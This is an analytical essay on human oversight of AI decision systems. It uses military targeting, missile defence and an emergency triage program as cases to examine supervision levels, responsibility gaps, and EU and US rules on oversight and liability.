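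In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly listed reliance on Maven as one cause of the strike, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both could be right, because software can work as intended while its users assume it contains information that nobody entered.

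The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that platforms such as Maven can flag old data and prompt further checks. The institute argues that if the military fed Maven old data, it failed to configure the system properly and could have prevented the error.

In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a plan to hold the review back until after the elections of 3 November. The Pentagon had still not published it on 26 November. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the human checks failed for lack of time, information or attention, each of which would need a different remedy.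 Meanwhile, Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection in its marketing, according to *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026).

### How much time planners could have bought

The planners could start checking targets before the day of the attack, so they did not have to work at the pace of missile defence, even though 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers would normally recheck such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 13 people working one 40-hour week.

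To use invented numbers, if this work cut the chance of hitting a school or similar site from one in 500 targets to one in 2,000, it would prevent an average of 1.5 such strikes over 1,000 targets. The 500 hours would be justified unless the checks were nearly useless. If the reviewers ran out of time, the attackers could strike the unchecked buildings later.

Commanders would answer that surprise matters on the first day of a war, when leaders and mobile launchers may disappear after the first explosion. This justifies speed for those targets, but it is a much weaker reason to hurry a strike on a fixed compound that had been on file for years. Even if a fixed site matters on the first day, the checks can be done beforehand.

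Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July, the US commander in the region was reportedly telling the Pentagon that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war continued. That weakens the claim that the pace was necessary, though it doesn't prove a slower campaign would have done as well.

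### Fast defence and human judgment

One argument for automatic defence is that if an officer must approve each shot, an attacker can get through by firing more missiles than the officer can approve in time. A radar 20 metres above the sea first detects a missile flying five metres above the water at about 28 kilometres. At 700 metres per second, the missile arrives 40 seconds later. If four appear together and the officer needs ten seconds to examine and approve each shot, the fourth approval comes at about the moment of impact, which leaves no time for the interceptor to reach its target.

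Critics can reply that the Patriot crews in Kuwait faced no such salvo. An attack by dozens of missiles may justify automatic fire, but keeping it on during quiet nights puts every passing aircraft at risk. Crews could use automatic mode only when there is evidence of a heavy attack, and return to human approval when the attack ends. This would not cover a surprise attack like the one on the *Stark*, so some ships will need automatic fire before they have any warning. They can still restrict it to narrow criteria and to directions from which no friendly aircraft should come. Another common safeguard, limiting a weapon to targets without people on board, would not have saved the Tornado, because the computer misclassified it as a missile.

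The argument for human judgment in attacks on people and buildings is that the decision depends on facts that a target's coordinates don't include. A barracks may have become a school, or a fighter may be trying to surrender. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Someone has to notice such facts and have the authority to call off the strike.

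Human approval did not prevent many of the worst mistakes. A crew fired on the Tornado, and human reviewers probably examined the Minab compound. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the Minab error, because software can compare old and new images, and a simple internet search would have found the school.

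This reply is a good argument against treating approval as a safeguard in itself, but it gives little reason to remove the person, because software can do those comparisons and still leave the decision to her. As in the triage department, the software could be allowed to act alone only in the safer direction. It could suspend a planned strike whenever it found signs of a school, but only a person could add a target or lift the suspension. Wrongly suspending a strike on a fixed building would usually delay it by a few hours. Missile defence has no equally safe option, because holding fire can also kill people.

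Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards. According to IBTimes UK, the Pentagon review found that US personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school. If so, they could have started looking for other old entries in the target list that same day, when most of the month's 13,000 strikes were still to come.

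### What governments say about human control

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump mentioned agreement on some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account included a call to keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

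Even a written promise of this kind would need to define "involvement". The promise would change nothing for missile defence if switching Phalanx to automatic counted as involvement, and neither navy would be likely to keep it if involvement meant approving each shot. The agreement between Xi and Joe Biden in November 2024 was narrower and easier to interpret, since it concerned human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

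The United Nations talks face the same difficulty with more participants. A group of government experts meets in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2023 the group received a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference in 2026. The mandate requires consensus, so a single government can block a text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026.

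The United States brings its directive's standard of "appropriate" judgment to the group. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets this to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. This interpretation is stricter than the directive, which requires a way to deactivate a weapon but does not guarantee that every autonomous weapon will leave enough time to stop a particular attack.

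China's 2018 position paper set a different threshold. It described the autonomous weapons of concern as having several features, including that they operate without human control from start to finish and that nobody can switch them off. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside that description, even if it finished its attack before anyone could reach the switch.

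## Who answers for a decision at each supervision level

Suppose the triage program puts the man with the swollen ankle in the slower queue, his blood sugar keeps falling, and he has a seizure that leaves him with lasting brain damage. His family could seek answers from the program's developer, the hospital, the nurse, or the manager who chose the supervision level. Answering for the harm can mean explaining it, taking the blame, or paying compensation, and one party need not do all three. For example, an insurer may pay even if nobody deserves blame.

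The developer's responsibility is much the same at every supervision level, but the responsibilities of the nurse, the manager and the hospital change.

| Supervision level | What the nurse answers for | What the manager and the hospital answer for |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Accepting the proposal, if she had the time and information to question it | How many approvals they gave her, and what her screen showed |
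| On the loop | Missing the warning, if she was free to respond | How often they knew a response would come too late |
| Out of the loop | Nothing | Leaving such cases unsupervised, and how well they checked the results |

### When nobody seems responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns from experience can fully predict what it will do, so there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon attacks the wrong people, the programmer could not foresee its choice of target, the commander did not make that choice, and punishing a machine is pointless. Sparrow thought a war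 can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

The man's case seems to fit. Nobody at the developer wrote a rule sending confused diabetics to the slower queue, because the program learned its patterns from old records. With no human in the loop, nobody at the hospital knew about his assignment either.

But they could foresee mistakes of this kind. If the program misses one hidden emergency in every 1,000 low-priority patients, and the department sees 100 such patients a day, it will miss about 36 a year. A manager who knew that figure when she approved the program answers for accepting it. If nobody had measured it, she answers for that instead. The gap in responsibility therefore covers only this one rating.

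Some harm will still be nobody's fault. The hospital may have tested the program thoroughly and found that it missed fewer emergencies than the nurses did, and the man may still have been one of the 36. Sparrow's conclusion is hard to apply here, because returning the decision to the nurses would harm more patients. Medicine already deals with blameless harm, such as rare reactions to a drug. Sweden, Denmark and New Zealand compensate many injured patients without requiring proof of fault. That settles who pays, but the family may also want an explanation and some assurance that the hospital will change the rule. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are several responsibility gaps for this reason, with separate ones for blame, for explanation and for people's awareness of their duty to prevent harm.

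Several parties often contribute to a bad decision. Yang and colleagues expect liability to be fairly clear for narrow tools and harder to assign as more parties become involved. For example, the developer may have trained the program on another hospital's patients, a contractor may have left the medication list out of the data feed, and the hospital may have set the threshold too high. Each could truthfully say that the other two contributed. A contract that assigns these tasks in advance would help the patient's family more than a theory of blame applied afterwards.

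### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can end up absorbing the blame despite having had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

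People in this position are sometimes at fault. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver was the only one who faced a criminal court, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

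The triage nurse is most exposed to blame when she is in the loop, because her name is on the approval. If the hospital sends her 60 proposals an hour and a proper review takes three minutes, she can review only 20 and has to accept the other 40 more or less blindly. The US delegation to the United Nations weapons talks similarly argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each recommended strike is exercising "little, if any, judgment" (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

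Safety investigators apply a substitution test by asking whether a colleague with the same training, information and workload would probably have done the same. If most of the department's nurses would have accepted the proposal for the man, disciplining this one will not protect the next patient, but if most would have noticed how slowly he was answering, she has something to explain. When a nurse is on the loop, the department's drills help answer that question. Two responses in ten came too late in those drills, so a manager who saw the results and changed nothing had accepted that some responses would be late.

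Human-out-of-the-loop control may not protect a nurse from blame, even though it gives her no supervisory role. A relative could still ask why she walked past a patient twice without noticing him. She would have a good answer only if a written rule stated that nobody was supervising his place in the queue.

The available penalties also push blame towards the nurse. A nursing regulator can end her career, but it has no power over the engineer who trained the program or, usually, over the manager who set her workload. Methnani and colleagues list accountability to courts, professional bodies, elected representatives, independent auditors and the public. They mention professional certification as one way to make developers' responsibilities explicit.

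Elish's idea is a good warning about who tends to get blamed. It doesn't show how to divide the blame properly, and a careless supervisor could use it as an excuse.

### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" in 2018, which Calvert (2025) summarises in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and intentions. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who can control it and bears moral responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also required that this person understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly hold them to account.

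The triage program fails the tracking condition. A good clinician would see slow answers from a man on insulin as a reason to test his blood sugar, but a program that only predicts the use of tests and treatments doesn't respond to that reason. A nurse in the loop is also part of the system, so she can make up for this, but only if she has time to look at him. At 60 proposals an hour she doesn't, so the nurse and program together still fail the condition.

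If nobody has told the nurse that the program ignores blood sugar, her approval doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, because she doesn't understand what she is approving. A medical director who knew the program's limits, signed for its use and could switch it off would satisfy the condition, even if nobody monitored the program's decisions.

These conditions are more practical than the other two ideas because a hospital can check them before anyone is hurt. Calvert and colleagues have developed a method for automated driving that scores how much meaningful control each person connected with the system can exert. A hospital could do something similar by listing everyone involved, from the developer to the nurse, and asking what each person knows and can change.

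But the conditions do not specify whose reasons count. Calvert distinguishes distant reasons, such as society's values, from close ones, such as those of a driver at the wheel. A hospital board may want shorter queues while the nurse wants to keep one man under observation. A program that cuts the average wait tracks the board's reason rather than hers. A hospital could also formally satisfy the tracing condition by naming a director who has no budget to fix problems.

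Calvert also describes Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal for weapons, which requires the human to be both a "fail-safe actor" and an "accountability attractor". The two roles belong together because someone held accountable for a failure they could not prevent is in Elish's crumple zone.

### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight. He argues that people often cannot do the supervising these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies legitimise systems that nobody should have adopted, because officials can answer any doubt about the algorithm by pointing to the person checking it. Wilson and colleagues quote his warning that agencies can use such policies "to shirk accountability for any harms that result".

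At a purchasing meeting, a doctor might object that the triage program ignores blood sugar. The supplier replies that a nurse approves every decision, and the hospital buys the program. If a patient later has a seizure, the hospital might tell the family that a qualified nurse reviewed the case. The hospital would then have used her approval both to justify accepting a known flaw and to explain its consequences, although nobody checked whether she could catch it.

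Supervision may be a real safeguard if someone has to show that it works, and Green largely agrees. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight is effective. The public would be able to review and approve this justification before the system goes into use. For the hospital, the evidence might be that nurses on an ordinary shift caught most of the program's known mistakes within 15 minutes.

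This reply is convincing, but hard to put into practice. Hospitals would be testing their own safeguards, and a nurse who knows about a test will probably be more alert. The results also no longer apply once the program or the staffing changes. Even with a good result, someone has to have decided that the remaining risk is acceptable, and has to answer for that decision. If the nurses catch 60% of the 36 missed emergencies, about 14 patients a year are still at risk.

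### An honest gap or a nominal supervisor

An openly unsupervised system can be more accountable than one with a nominal supervisor. Suppose the medical director signs a document stating that no person checks placements in the slower queue and that she expects the program to miss no more than one emergency in 1,000 patients. She also commits to suspending the program if an audit finds more. After the seizure, the family knows whom to ask and can compare the program's results with the limit she signed. If the overloaded nurse is in the loop instead, an investigation will probably start with her click and may go no further.

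The arrangement works only if the director has the power to stop the program, the money to audit it and something to lose if the promise fails. Otherwise, the blame just moves to someone more senior who still has little control over the program. Patients should also know that nobody is checking its decisions, so that they or their relatives can speak up.

Removing an overloaded nurse from the approval step makes it clearer who is responsible, but it may also make patients less safe. Even when overloaded, she may catch one missed emergency in 20, or about two of the 36 a year. The hospital should therefore remove her only if the time this frees will prevent more harm elsewhere, for example by letting her walk around the waiting room regularly. A supervisor with enough time, information and authority would be better than either arrangement.

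### The EU's rules on human oversight

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The high-risk list in Annex III, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical aid, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A system stays on the list even if a person makes the decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of high-risk software that flags life-threatening calls in a queue while a human call-taker makes the decision. Software that only transcribes calls is not high-risk, and neither is a display that shows a commander where casualties are and how warm their bodies are, as long as it doesn't rank them. These examples illustrate the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026 (*Draft Commission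 guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*).

The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the main rule on supervision. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
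- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation;
- stop the system safely.

The article does not mention the three supervision levels, require approval for each decision, or set a response time. A stop button would satisfy the last item but would help only the patients who arrived after the man. The word "proportionate" probably allows a program to summon the resuscitation team by itself. Assigning a patient to a slower queue would be harder to defend if nobody could correct it in time, because the fourth item requires that someone be able to reverse a particular result. The article also falls short of Green's proposal, since it requires a design that people can oversee effectively but no published measure of how often they catch mistakes. Only remote biometric identification needs separate confirmation by two people, with exceptions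 for law enforcement and border control.

Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a serious enough risk;
- report serious incidents to the developer and the authorities;
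- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell patients that it is using the system to help make decisions about them.

The words "authority" and "support" may protect the nurse. If she could not change the queue, or had 60 approvals an hour, the hospital would struggle to show that it had complied. But the developer's instructions could work against her. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter if the system causes harm. A developer could require clinicians to verify every rating independently, knowing that no busy department can do so.

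Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the start for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The later date could matter for triage because the Commission's emergency department example excludes tools that perform clinical assessment or diagnosis, which are often medical devices.

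Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore keep using a 2026 program for years without being subject to Article 14. The same European Union regulation weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

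### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Decisions that use health data are allowed only if the patient has given explicit consent or a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. A confused patient cannot give valid consent, and the article has no express exception for emergencies. A European hospital that wants to run triage with no human in the loop therefore needs a specific legal basis, even where waiting for approval would be dangerous.

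Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Wilson and colleagues expect most AI systems to fall outside it because a person has some part in the decision. A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on 7 December 2023 made it harder to avoid the article on that ground. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, partly because the woman's legal protection would otherwise have had a gap.

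If nurses nearly always accept the program's ratings, a patient could argue that the program makes the decision. The case may not apply to triage, since it was about credit and involved two separate companies. A high acceptance rate could also mean that the program is usually right. The hospital would have a stronger position if it could show that nurses examine patients and sometimes change the rating.

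When a contract or consent permits an automated decision, Article 22 entitles the person to human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. The article sets no deadline, and a review after the man's seizure could assess the decision but would come too late to change its outcome.

### Who pays under EU law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, while older products stay under the 1985 directive.

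Several of its rules apply at every supervision level. The developer cannot reduce what it owes the man by arguing that the nurse should have caught the mistake, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. It remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce. If the developer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the program was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

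The family could still lose, because a program that misses a few emergencies is not necessarily defective. The test is whether it provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody expects perfect triage. A claim against the hospital would usually depend on national negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but has withdrawn it.

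### US rules and time-critical software

According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a US law of December 2016 exempts clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information about patients, and must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

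The last criterion matters most for urgent decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says a professional may be unable to make that independent review when a decision is time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the January guidance moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the overall approach, and left unclear which decisions count as time-critical. The reasoning resembles the time test, in that a nurse with ten seconds to act on a recommendation can't check it, so her presence is no reason to exempt the software.

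Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the FDA's concern controversial because doctors make urgent decisions all the time and the agency's only cited evidence on automation bias is a 2004 aerospace article. The criticism of the citation is fair, but even a doctor who is used to urgent decisions needs time to find out why a program disagrees with her.

The man's case is hard to classify because the recommendation for the slower queue didn't look time-critical when it appeared, and became so only because it was wrong. If the FDA judged urgency by the program's rating, the most dangerous under-triage would receive the least scrutiny. It would be safer to judge urgency by the most urgent patient the program might plausibly assess.

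The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so tools for patients are generally devices, according to the CITI Program. Covington points out that the 2026 guidance does not address tools for patients.

None of this determines who compensates the man, because US state courts handle negligence and product claims. In many states, the maker of a drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning the clinician. If a court extended that doctrine to triage software, a line about blood sugar in the manual could move much of the responsibility to the nurse or her employer.

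### The records each level needs

An investigator can divide responsibility fairly only if the hospital recorded the relevant facts at the time. Those facts differ by supervision level.

| Record | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the level, and why | Name, date, and why approval was worth the delay | Name, date, and evidence that people usually respond in time | Name, date, the error rate accepted, and why nobody supervises |
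| What the supervisor saw | The proposal and the patient details on her screen | What the board showed, and from what time | Nothing, so keep the program's inputs and output instead |
| Time available | Cases waiting, and time spent on this one | First warning sign, her response, and the last moment it could have helped | The estimated intervention window |
| Override | Whether she accepted, changed or refused the proposal | Any override, including attempts that failed | None in time, so keep later corrections and changes to the rules |

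At every level, the hospital should also record the program's version and settings, because an update may have replaced the program by the time anyone investigates. The six-month minimum for keeping logs in Article 26 is too short. Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, with an outer limit of ten years in most cases. A hospital that deleted its logs after seven months could lose the evidence that its nurse had no time to respond.

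Some of these records must exist before the program starts. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before first using it, and to describe how they will supervise it. The Commission has asked for comments on a questionnaire for this assessment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The hospital could also record in the assessment who chose the supervision level.

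The way a hospital collects records can also influence decisions. If the nurse has to type a reason to override the program but can accept its proposal with one click, accepting is easier on a busy night. The hospital could instead ask for a reason in a random sample of both overrides and acceptances.

Records can create a crumple zone too. Software logs every click the nurse makes, to the second, but the decision to give her 60 approvals an hour may exist only in someone's memory of a meeting. An investigator who works from the logs will find her mistake first and may find nothing else. Methnani and colleagues argue that audits should cover the decisions of everyone involved with a system as well as its technical behaviour. In the man's case, that includes staffing decisions. If the nurse asked for a second reviewer in March and the manager refused, the file that records her click should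 also include the request and the refusal.
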